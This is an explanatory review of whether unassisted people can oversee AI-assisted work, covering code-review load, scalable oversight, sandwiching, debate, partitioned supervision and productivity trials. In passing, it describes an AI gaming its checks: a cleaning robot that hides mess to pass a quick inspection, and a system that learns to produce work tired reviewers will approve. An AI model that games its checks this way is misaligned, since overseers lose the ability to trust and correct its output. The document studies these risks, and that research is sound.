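# Can unassisted people oversee AI-assisted work?

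## What the gap is and why overseers face it

In most software companies, a developer who wants to change a program sends the change to a colleague, who reads it and decides whether to accept it. Until recently developers wrote these changes themselves, but many now describe the task to AI agents, programs that write and test code on their own, and submit the result. They can submit several times as much code as they did two years ago, while their colleagues have no more time to review it. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 others there. One interviewee could now produce five changes a day, and another estimated that reading everything sent to him could take eight hours a day. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes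 Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a different company for 28 months and found that the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

Programmers call such a proposed change a pull request, and they call reading it code review. Reviewers comment on particular lines, the author answers and revises, and the reviewers then accept or reject the change. If they accept it, someone merges it into the program. Code review developed as a lighter substitute for code inspection, which involved formal meetings and assigned roles. Teams use code review to find defects and to spread knowledge of the code among the people who will maintain it.

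Software is the best-documented case of a wider problem. An AI-assisted actor is a person or organisation that produces work with substantial help from AI and is answerable for it. An overseer is anyone with the task and authority to check another's work and stop or correct it, such as a code reviewer, an auditor, a judge or a regulator. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is about the oversight of AI systems, but its account also applies to the oversight of people. In that account, an overseer monitors and intervenes, and intervening requires both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the control to act on it. For example, a code reviewer may have the authority to block a change but not understand it well enough to see what is wrong.

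Their definition allows for technical support, so a person who checks work with the help of AI is still an overseer, but an assisted one. An unassisted overseer checks without AI. Wholly unassisted code reviewers are already rare where the tools are easy to get. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 82% of respondents had used AI for review themselves, and only 1% had no experience of AI review. Unassisted overseers are still needed as a baseline to tell what the AI help adds and whether the human in an assisted pair contributes anything.

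### Volume, difficulty and access

The capability gap is the difference between what an AI-assisted actor can produce and what the overseer can evaluate. The gap can be in volume, difficulty or both. People often confuse these two kinds of gap with each other and with lack of access, a separate problem that has nothing to do with the overseer's ability.

An overseer faces a volume gap when they could judge any one piece of work but not all of it. The limit is their review capacity, the amount of work they can check properly in a given time. The median survey respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. With eight hours a week, a reviewer has twelve minutes for each of forty pull requests, but only six minutes each if there are eighty. Each pull request is no harder to review than before, and a second reviewer with the same hours would bring the time back to twelve minutes.

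A difficulty gap remains however much time the overseer has. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way nearly everyone views their mail. The team noticed only after the change was in. Changes like this can pass their tests, and a reviewer has to know what else depends on the code to see the fault. It is hard to tell from outside, though, which gap caused a reviewer to miss a particular fault, because someone who missed it in six minutes might have found it in sixty or might never have found it.

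With an access gap, the overseer cannot see the work or lacks the tools to examine it. This is a long-standing complaint in auditing. The PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of US public companies, warned in 2025 that auditors who use the work of specialists from other professions typically lack the specialists' expertise and may not have complete access to their work. An auditor can therefore face difficulty and access problems together. Outside evaluators of AI companies can have even less access. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a voluntary standard for such evaluators that sets conditions for access to AI systems, data and documentation but does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system.

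The main problem therefore varies by overseer. Code reviewers can see the whole change, so their main problem is volume, though unfamiliar code also brings difficulty. Maintainers, who run open-source projects, face the same problems but have less control over who sends them work. GitHub, which hosts many of these projects, reports in *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026) that the time needed to review extra contributions has in many cases grown faster than the number of maintainers. Journal editors also face volume. The AI task force of the journal *Organization Science* found in *More Versus Better* (2026) that a growing number of low-quality, AI-augmented submissions was straining the journal's operations. The peer reviewers who receive these manuscripts face difficulty as well as volume. Financial auditors have less volume to deal with because they test samples, but they are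 more exposed to problems of difficulty and access. A regulator outside the company usually has to get access before anything else.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI work threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. That seems right for software firms and AI laboratories, but it fits auditors and regulators less well, since many of them already lacked the expertise or the files.

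What could help depends on the kind of gap. Hiring more reviewers narrows a volume gap but may do nothing for a difficulty gap. An AI assistant might narrow both, provided the overseer can tell when the assistant is wrong. Neither extra reviewers nor an AI assistant will get a regulator a document that the company has withheld.

### What oversight relied on in place of equal skill

Overseers have seldom matched the people they oversee or redone their work. A journal editor does not rerun the experiments in a paper. Under *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling in the US, an auditor may test only some of the items in an account and draw conclusions about the whole. In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that an appeal court may not reverse a trial judge's plausible finding of fact merely because it would have weighed the evidence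 differently. The court reasoned that repeating the trial judge's efforts would add very little accuracy and take up a great deal of judicial resources. It also argued that trial judges become expert at finding facts by doing it. That expertise is a reason to defer only to the extent that the judge actually did the fact-finding.

All these arrangements rely on the first person having worked with some care, and on the overseer having an easy way to notice when they did not. These easy ways were mostly informal.

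Producing anything used to take effort, which kept much careless work from reaching an overseer. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* recalls that people who contributed to open-source projects by mailing list had to subscribe, learn the group's habits, format the change correctly and explain why it mattered. That did not guarantee quality, but most contributions came from someone who had engaged with the project. AI can now generate a pull request in seconds, while reviewing one takes as much effort as before. The effort required to contribute also kept out capable newcomers, and projects worked for years to reduce it. Even before generative AI, maintainers were coping with floods of reports from automated scanners. AI removes most of the remaining effort, for nearly everyone at once.

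Finished work also used to carry visible signs of the effort behind it. A peer reviewer's blog post, *Academic Reviewing Is Not Fun Anymore* (2026), describes the old rule of thumb that a paper that looked bad probably was bad, so a reviewer could reject it without untangling the method. Manuscripts now read smoothly whatever their quality, so reviewers have to spend longer judging them. This is one person's account, but the survey by Newman and colleagues found a similar pattern. Compared with the time before AI-assisted authoring, 47% of respondents said they less often saw pull request descriptions that left out needed context, and 20% said more often. Yet 49% said that authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change, against 26% who said less often. One interviewee had asked authors why they had done something a certain way and was told, "AI just did this and I left it like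 that." According to these responses, descriptions have improved while authors' understanding has got worse, so a reviewer who judges the understanding by the description will now be wrong more often.

An author's track record is less useful to reviewers now for the same reason. Reviewers used to read a colleague's code lightly if they knew that the colleague wrote sound code. They can no longer tell how much of a change the colleague wrote, or even read, so one interviewee now gives every pull request "the exact same scrutiny as if an intern has written the code". In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most respondents said they expected different communication from authors when they thought that AI had written a pull request.

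Shared training also helped reviewers. People who had learned the same trade, and often the same codebase, could guess where a colleague was likely to make mistakes, and they had usually discussed the design beforehand. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, more respondents agreed than disagreed that authors now discuss design with them less in advance. Interviewees found that AI tools miss conventions that only the team knows, particularly in old code where some patterns are current and others obsolete. Review also used to renew the shared training, because authors learned from the comments. Now 62% of respondents say that reviewing feels less like mentoring, and 19% disagree. Some interviewees believed that authors were just passing review comments on to an agent.

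Reviewers also used to have more time. When a change took days to write, they could catch up, and a mistake could surface before anyone built on it. One interviewee's team now has several interdependent pull requests in progress at once, which makes it impossible to know what merging any one of them will do. Authors also press reviewers for speed. Another interviewee said, "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

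In the same survey, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. Several interviewees welcomed the shift because AI tools now catch the small faults that used to take up their attention. This is a better use of skilled reviewers' time, but it also depends more on the author's ability to explain what a code change is for, and 56% of respondents said they put more effort than before into checking that a pull request addresses the right problem.

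### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

AI researchers had already met the same difficulty when training machines. Dario Amodei and colleagues called it scalable oversight in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Their example is a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, its trainers would reward it according to how happy a user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the trainers use a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that hides the mess under a rug passes the quick check but would fail the thorough one. Amodei and colleagues propose inspecting a small share of cases thoroughly, a random 10% in one suggested experiment, to learn which quick checks predict the thorough verdict and under what conditions. A journal reviewer who took clean prose as a sign of sound method was relying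 on a quick check of this kind, and the conditions under which it worked have changed.

In that first version the problem is volume, since the user could judge the office given an afternoon. Later definitions focus more on difficulty. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) combines the two problems, saying that frequent human evaluation is expensive and that complex behaviour is hard to evaluate at all. These definitions hardly mention access, presumably because a laboratory can inspect its own model when it likes.

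Research on scalable oversight applies only partly to AI-assisted people. Its experiments measure how well a weaker judge does against a stronger producer, and that question is the same whether the producer is a model or a person using one. But an overseer can call a person in for questioning, and a person can lose a job or a licence. Experiments with models don't test how these affect oversight.

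Researchers can study a difficulty gap only if someone knows the right answer, and that person cannot be the overseer. Bowman and colleagues adopted a 2021 proposal called sandwiching, which places a model between two groups of people. Non-experts, who know less than the model, try to get reliable work out of it without help from experts. The experts, who know enough for the task, score the result only at the end.

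For their own trial they used answer keys in place of experts. Some participants answered exam questions, many on subjects that most people have never studied. Others had five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words, which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The exam questions imitate a difficulty gap and the rushed reading imitates a volume gap, though the researchers do not use those terms. Participants did better with the help of a fallible chat model than either they or the model did alone. Five people worked on each task, and the analysis left out one from each group who had scored far above the others without help (84% against 57% on the exam questions). The design only works with people who know less than the model, and those two apparently did not. A capability gap depends on both the overseer and the producer, so work that one reviewer cannot check may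 be routine for another.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Failures of oversight are hard to count because the person who would have recorded the failure is usually the one who missed it. Sandwiching experiments avoid this problem by checking people's judgments against known answers, but this limits them to tasks that somebody can already solve, which tend to be short. Theorists can state exactly when a weaker checker will catch a stronger producer's errors, given assumptions about what each can do, but their results don't show whether working reviewers meet those assumptions. Randomised experiments on workers can isolate AI's effect on speed or understanding, but they usually last only hours and use tasks the experimenter picked, and newer models soon replace the ones tested.

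Company records cover real work over long periods. He and colleagues had data on 802 developers. Those developers chose when to start using AI, so the exact size of its effect is uncertain. The available measures of quality count things such as reversed changes, which excludes any defect that nobody has found. A steady rate of reversals could mean that review still works or that nobody is catching the new mistakes.

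Surveys and interviews can show what the logs leave out, such as whether a reviewer felt able to judge, but they depend on memory and on who answers. Newman and colleagues approached developers at one company, and about 9% took part. The interviewees were mainly people with the heaviest review loads. They complained of seeing the same mistakes repeated across pull requests, but more survey respondents said that this had become rarer (32%) than more common (24%).

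A single well-described case can show that something happened and how, but not how often it happens. Court and complaint records include only the errors that somebody caught and thought worth contesting, so a rising count may reflect more errors or more people looking for them. AI companies' reports about themselves contain figures that no outsider could collect, and the companies choose which ones to publish. Statutes and professional standards set out what an overseer may demand, but only observing the overseer's staff at work would show whether they can understand what they receive.

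## Theories of when a weaker party can check a stronger one

A weak overseer can check a strong producer when checking an answer takes much less work than producing it. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to give 8,633 takes a while by hand, but confirming that 89 and 97 do so takes one multiplication. The check works the same way however the producer found the answer, with or without AI. Theories of oversight differ mainly over how much real work is like this, and over what an overseer can do about the rest.

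### Bounded and unbounded checks

In *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on university mathematics, Osano (2026) distinguishes bounded from unbounded checks. A bounded check easily confirms an answer without redoing the work. For example, a student who could not solve a differential equation can still substitute a proposed solution into it and see whether the two sides match. An unbounded check has no such shortcut. A checker needs roughly the same competence as a model's builder to decide whether a population's growth follows an exponential curve or one that levels off. Osano thinks the checker often needs more competence than the builder, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid.

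Bounded checks differ in how much they settle. The multiplication settles the question about 8,633 completely. A software test covers only the inputs that someone thought to test. A probability above 1 proves that a calculation went wrong, but a probability of 0.4 may be wrong too. A proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that mechanically verifies every step of a formally written proof. It can settle whether the proof establishes the statement as written, but not whether that statement is the one people needed.

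Most work requires both bounded and unbounded checks. Someone reviewing a change to a payment system can run the tests, which is a bounded check. Whether the system should retry a failed payment at all and whether the author forgot a case are unbounded questions. Omissions are especially hard to check because the reviewer has nothing to examine and must work out what should be there, which is a good part of doing the job.

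Osano argues that AI is most useful for exactly the tasks that have no bounded check. That seems too strong, since programmers use AI heavily and can test much of what it writes. The bigger danger is that people take the result of a bounded check as the answer to the unbounded question. Osano cites a 2003 study by Selden and Selden in which undergraduates judged whether purported proofs proved their theorems. The students were often wrong, and tended to judge by format and symbols instead of logic.

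Even when work is easier to understand than to create, it may still be too hard for an overseer to understand. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than devising it, but that both could be beyond the smartest human. This claim is only about what is possible, so it doesn't help predict when ordinary overseers will no longer be able to understand the work.

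### Whether tools can rescue the human judge

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) think AI researchers are now reaching the limits of their comprehension with benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* describes a "post-comprehension regime", which a benchmark enters when people can no longer do at least one of four things: write hard enough questions, verify the reference answers, judge a long answer as a whole, or tell a difficult question from a badly posed one. An overseer of AI-assisted work would mostly face the second and third problems.

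Marro and colleagues argue that tools do not remove the limit on what people can check, because a person must still operate a tool correctly, interpret its output and trust the way it was built. As solutions get longer and more complex, they argue, these tasks eventually exceed human capacity, however good the tools are. They do not test this claim, and it is false for some tools. Adding a thousand figures in a spreadsheet takes no more understanding than adding ten. The claim is more plausible when a reviewer has to combine the results of many tools, each of which covers part of the work.

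Critics make three objections to formal proof as a general solution. Many tasks resist formal statement, a formal statement may itself be wrong, and proof checkers need a lot of human guidance. They argue that using AI to write the proofs doesn't help, because if a proof is too long for people to read, they have to trust the AI that wrote it. This argument is mistaken, because what people have to trust is the proof checker, which applies the same rules to every line whoever wrote it and however long the proof is. They also have to read the statement and its definitions, but these are usually far shorter than the proof. The need for human guidance has also shrunk as AI systems have learned to write formal proofs. The first two objections are much stronger. Nobody has a formal specification of a fair audit or a sensible software design, so for most overseers a proof checker covers only a small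 part of the job.

Marro and colleagues propose that people stop certifying whole answers and rule only on specific allegations of error. A critic, which may be another AI model, has to produce what they call a witness, such as a counterexample or a failing test, that proves the error and that a judge can verify from a short excerpt. A judge who could not vouch for a fifty-page proof may well be able to tell whether line 212 follows from line 211. Some theory supports this approach. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved in 2024 that, for a broad class of problems, a judge with limited computing power can settle a debate between two much stronger systems without being able to solve the problem itself.

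A valid witness shows that an answer is wrong, but the answer may still be wrong if no critic finds one. The method also needs someone with the skill and motivation to look. In litigation, the opposing lawyer fills this role, and if that lawyer reports that a cited case does not exist, the judge can easily verify it. A code reviewer usually has no opponent to rely on.

Marro and colleagues had eight models write 352 mathematics questions, answer one another's, and allege errors in the answers. A panel of other models ruled on each allegation, and people with a master's degree or doctorate decided when the panel was not unanimous. The researchers then replaced the human adjudicators with each of the models in turn, including the old and weak GPT-3.5. The ranking of the eight models hardly changed, with correlations of 0.98 or more. They take this as a sign that checking a specific claim stays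 feasible even when the judge is far weaker than the models being judged.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper's counts imply that adjudicators upheld about 96% of some 620 allegations, so a judge who upheld every one without reading it would have produced nearly the same ranking. The hard test for a weak judge is rejecting persuasive false allegations, and the experiment contained few of them. The human adjudicators were also free to use AI, so the results are little evidence of how well unassisted people would judge. Other researchers have tried to measure how quickly a judge's reliability falls as the producer gets stronger, using models based on Elo ratings, the scores used in chess.

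### Experts who can only rule answers out

A cardiologist may be certain that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that such verdicts are enough to measure how often an AI system is right, even if no single expert could answer the questions.

Suppose each question has K possible answers, exactly one of them correct, and each answer has its own specialist. For every question, the organiser picks a specialist at random and asks only whether the correct answer lies in that specialist's field. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, while a "no" rules out one option. The estimate is based on how often the AI system avoided the ruled-out option on the questions that got a "no".

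Let A be the system's accuracy and q the share of these questions on which it avoids the ruled-out option. A correct answer always avoids it. A wrong answer is one of K − 1 wrong options, and because the organiser chose the specialist at random, each of those is equally likely to be the one ruled out. A wrong answer therefore hits the ruled-out option with probability 1/(K − 1) and avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). Putting the two cases together:

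q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1) = (A + K − 2)/(K − 1)

Solving for A gives the estimator:

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, the formula is A = 3q − 2. Suppose specialists have ruled out one option on each of 300 questions, and the system chose the ruled-out option on 30. It avoided that option on the other 270, so q is 0.9 and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70%. Counting errors gives the same result. Each wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being the ruled-out option, so 30 such choices imply about 90 wrong answers out of 300.

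Estimating accuracy from ruled-out options is less precise than estimating it from correct answers. In this example the standard error is about 5.2 percentage points, against 2.6 if the organiser had the correct answers to the same 300 questions. To match that precision, the organiser would need 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many questions, here about 3.9 times as many, or 1,157. The multiple grows quickly when there are many options and the system is usually wrong. With sixteen options and an accuracy of 20%, the organiser would need 71 times as many questions. Yin and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked a model to sort Japanese financial reports into sixteen industries. On their smaller dataset, the average estimate was 10.75% from ruled-out options and 19.35% from a sample with known answers.

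The method also depends on the random choice of specialist. If specialists could choose what to rule out, they would probably pick obviously wrong options, which a decent system would rarely choose. The system in the example might then choose only 15 of the 300 ruled-out options, and its estimated accuracy would rise to 85% even though its answers were no better. The specialists must also be right when they rule an option out, and the list of options must include the correct one. Yin and colleagues did not test this with working specialists, because they generated the verdicts from answers they already had.

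This method gives an overseer only an error rate. If a health regulator learned that a clinic's AI-assisted diagnoses are right 70% of the time, it could decide whether the clinic may keep using the system, but it would not know which patients to call back. The method also needs questions with a fixed list of answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can be put in this form. When a large service fails, for instance, the engineers for each component can say whether the fault is in theirs.

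### The arithmetic of volume

None of this helps an overseer who doesn't have enough time to review the work. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week and needs one hour for each submission. With eight submissions a week, she has two hours to spare. Then the authors start using AI and send her sixteen. If she still spends an hour on each, she completes ten and the backlog grows by six a week. After ten weeks, sixty submissions are waiting, and a new one will wait six weeks. If she instead divides her time evenly among all sixteen, there is no backlog and the process looks healthy from outside, but each submission gets 37.5 minutes instead of the hour it needs.

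In this example, the trouble starts at eleven submissions, well before the number doubles. How many extra submissions a team can handle depends on its spare time, and many review teams had little to begin with.

The hour per submission isn't fixed either. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), on research done with AI, points out that postponed checking gets harder because the checker has to reconstruct sources, assumptions and earlier decisions. If waiting lengthens each review to 75 minutes, our reviewer completes only eight a week and the backlog grows by eight instead of six. The work also grows when submissions affect one another, since eight submissions form 28 pairs that might conflict and sixteen form 120.

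Automating bounded checks can offset a rise in volume. Suppose the reviewer spends half of her hour on each submission verifying things a machine could check, such as whether the tests pass. Automating those checks leaves thirty minutes of judgement per submission, so sixteen submissions take eight hours. She can then handle the doubled volume with the same two hours to spare, as long as the automatic checks are sound and the remaining questions fit into half an hour. Once only unbounded questions remain, this kind of automation can't help any further, and more growth in volume reduces the time for judgement.

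### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the amount of oversight a process needs minus the amount it gets. The definition covers shortfalls caused by volume, difficulty and neglect. It is meant for AI companies that automate their own research, but it also applies to other overseers. If sixteen submissions need an hour each and the reviewer spends ten hours on them, the gap is six hours. If her manager rewards her for writing code and she spends only five hours on review, the gap is eleven hours, even though her ability and available time are unchanged. The paper therefore distinguishes oversight capacity from oversight achieved. An organisation can have a large oversight gap without any capability gap if it chooses not to review the work.

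AI can reduce the need for oversight by making fewer errors than people do, but it can also increase that need by making more errors or by producing more experiments, code and decisions for someone to review. Faster progress can also raise the stakes of each decision, so that the same error rate calls for closer checking.

Automation can also increase or reduce the amount of oversight achieved. It may free skilled people to review, and AI agents leave detailed logs for overseers to examine. An employer can also monitor an agent continuously in ways that would be impractical or unacceptable with an employee. But a company may respond to automation by employing fewer people who could review the work. Those who remain may no longer know the code in detail, or may be unable to follow results that rest on unfamiliar mathematics. Chan and colleagues add that researchers may use the time they save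 to make AI more capable, which would increase the need for oversight again.

The definition is more useful for sorting these effects than for adding them up, because hours can measure a volume gap but not a difficulty gap. Chan and colleagues look at changes rather than set an absolute level of need, since people disagree about how much delay or cost oversight is worth. Among other measures, they propose counting the defects in finished AI-produced work and comparing work that received more oversight with work that received less. A company could learn a good deal about its volume gap this way, but it would miss defects that nobody there can recognise even on a second look.

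### How overseers may lose the skill to oversee

The theories so far treat the overseer's ability as fixed while the work changes. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation also weakens that ability. Designers automate the routine parts of a job and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But operators kept up the necessary skills by doing the routine parts. As automation improves, they get less practice and are less prepared for the rare failures when they must take over. Osano notes that later research on aviation, medicine and process control supports her argument.

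*Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applies this to work that AI does from start to finish. It defines a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the least understanding a person in a given role must keep to oversee the work. The person must be able to check more than whether an output looks plausible, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when the task should stop or go to someone else. Strength in one of these can't make up for the lack of another. The threshold is lower than the skill needed to do the job by hand. A developer may forget a programming language's syntax but must still be able to reason about what the program assumes and how it could fail. Lin and colleagues would test this by, for example, planting a bug and asking the developer to diagnose it without AI help.

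They also claim that oversight collapses suddenly below the threshold instead of declining steadily. They reason that AI makes up for people's missing understanding on ordinary days, and an anomaly then exposes the gap all at once. But the gap would appear just as suddenly if understanding had declined steadily, because nobody had tested it before the anomaly. They offer no measurements that show whether a threshold exists or where it is. Their advice to test people before something goes wrong makes sense either way.

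Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person supervising an AI agent tires of following a rapid stream of plans and actions and approving many of them. They describe experienced developers who treat an agent's stated plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and who assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also see a possible feedback loop. If an AI developer counts approvals as a sign of success and trains on them, the system will learn from tired people's approvals to produce work that is easy to approve. This would include confident summaries and simple-looking plans, which tired people approve even more readily. They accept that an AI developer could weaken the loop by auditing approvals against an independent measure.

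The evidence offered for lasting harm is weaker than the slogan suggests. Some of it consists of developers' own reports and an early study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. The argument also concerns users who direct an agent while supervising it. A separate reviewer who reads other people's work closely may get valuable practice from it, as code reviewers traditionally did.

One reply to the skill-loss arguments is that people have given up skills before without losing control. Chan and colleagues give the example of programmers, who moved from assembly language, which spells out a processor's individual instructions, to languages that hide those instructions. Programmers now write more complex software, and it still does roughly what they intend. Schools had a similar experience with calculators. Osano accepts this precedent but thinks it depended on students learning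 the basics first and on calculators being reliable and limited to a narrow part of the work. Generative AI offers plausible output at every level, including the levels where people would otherwise have learned to judge, and gives no clear signal when it is wrong. In reply to a similar comparison between agents and search engines, Mitchell and colleagues point out that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions.

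Another reply is that better AI makes the lost skill matter less. Suppose ten of every hundred pieces of work are faulty and a skilled reviewer catches eight, so two get through. If better AI reduces the faulty pieces to two and a less skilled reviewer catches one, only one gets through. Lin and colleagues respond that rare failures give people fewer chances to learn and may have the worst consequences. Whether the trade is good therefore depends on how serious the remaining faults are. It also depends on volume, because if output doubles, two faults get through again.

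The loss may also depend on how people use the tools. *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (2025) compared students who took notes with different amounts of AI help. Students with fully automatic notes put in the least mental effort and had the poorest comprehension. A design that gave students intermediate material to work with reduced the harm. Osano leaves open whether people must do a kind of work by hand before they can judge it, or whether that is just how schools have always taught.

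That question also matters for overseers who work without AI. An auditor who trained before AI tools existed may keep her judgement for the rest of her career, but her successors will have learned the trade with AI. If developing that judgement requires doing the work manually, they will not gain it just by giving up the tools when they become overseers.

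## Experiments on what AI adds to people's work and understanding

People who are keen to use AI may already have been faster than those who don't use it, so comparing the two groups doesn't reliably show what AI adds. Randomised trials avoid this problem by randomly assigning which people get AI, or which tasks they can use it on. The difference in results then measures the gap between assisted and unassisted work, at least for the people, tools and tasks in the trial.

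### Early trials of writing, consulting and coding

The best-known early trials date from 2023. Noy and Zhang gave professionals short writing tasks typical of their jobs. Those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time, and graders rated their texts higher. In a trial by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, management consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks on average. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reviews this research and finds that less experienced and less skilled workers tended to gain most in writing, consulting, call centres and legal question-answering. One exception was a trial with small business owners in Kenya, where AI advice helped those who were already doing well and made results worse for the others.

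Dell'Acqua and colleagues also set one task they chose because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right than consultants without it. Those using AI accepted its output when it was wrong.

Newer models have long since surpassed the ones in these trials, so the size of the gains is mostly of historical interest. The pattern may still help explain why polished work is now weaker evidence of its author's skill.

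Early coding trials also found large gains. In one, programmers with an AI assistant finished a task 55.5% faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, point out that the task was to write a very basic web server, which is unlike most software work and probably close to examples in the AI's training data. Studies of real work found that output rose 14% to 51%, but they measured it in lines of code, saved changes or pull requests. Those counts can rise without more getting done, since developers may split a job into smaller pieces and AI may write the same function at greater length, which still gives a reviewer more lines to read.

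### METR's trials with experienced developers

Becker and colleagues at the research organisation METR designed a trial to avoid both problems. They recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects, with an average of five years on their projects. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the tasks were already listed, nobody could raise the score by splitting them up afterwards. The outcome was the time developers reported spending on each task, including any changes after review.

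The developers completed 246 tasks and took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had forecast that AI would shorten the work by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had shortened it by 20%. Outside experts also expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

Screen recordings and interviews suggest some reasons. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They also knew their projects very well, and the AI lacked much of that unwritten knowledge. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or to unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time.

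The developers used tools from early 2025, mainly a code editor running Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is out of date. The more lasting finding is that experts doing familiar work, who had just spent many hours with the tools, were still wrong about whether AI had made them faster or slower. This is a reason to be cautious about every survey in which people estimate how much time AI saves them.

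METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, but calls the data an unreliable signal. Both confidence intervals run from a sizeable reduction to a 9% increase, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which the coin flip had ruled out AI. Others ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, and could not say how long any one task had taken.

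When developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up, the trial understates how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others. AI then saves 2.5 hours out of ten, or 25%. If the developer keeps two of the five faster tasks out of the trial, AI saves 1.5 hours out of the remaining eight, or 19%. The more AI helps with a task, the more likely the developer is to withhold it. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, and believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. An outside re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), starts from an overall speedup of about 6% and reaches 20% after adjusting for missing tasks and developers, using assumptions chosen to favour a high figure.

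METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, trials with set tasks, and trials that assign each developer to work either always or never with AI. Bennett and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial of the last kind in August 2026, registered as *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*. The one-day experiment assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian IT services firm to no AI, weaker AI or stronger AI. Participants had to add features to an internal application whose source code has never been online, and hidden automatic tests grade the results. The researchers dropped any task that the strongest model solved at the first attempt, and they run the models without people to see what the people add. They have not posted results yet.

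About 2,500 of the participants are "non-coders" who work in areas such as sales and marketing. All of them get AI, because the researchers thought it unfair to ask them to program without it, and the trial counts their score without AI as zero. If non-coders pass many of the tests, the trial will have measured a very large gap between what they can do with AI and without it, and they will have produced working code that they mostly cannot read.

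### What people understand of work they did with AI

Shen and Tamkin tested whether people understand code they have just written with AI. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. More than half had at least seven years' coding experience. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, including writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and supply a complete correct answer on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

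The group with AI took about 23 minutes and the group without it about 25, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On the quiz, the group with AI scored about 50% and the other group about 65%, a gap of 4.15 points out of 27. (A summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives 67% for the second group, but 4.15 points out of 27 is a gap of only about 15 percentage points.) People without AI scored higher at every level of experience, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI ran into more errors and learned from fixing them.

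Finding people who would work unaided was a problem here too. In the first pilot study, 35% of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so after a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

How people used the assistant made a large difference. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the participants with AI into six patterns:

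| How the person used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
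| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

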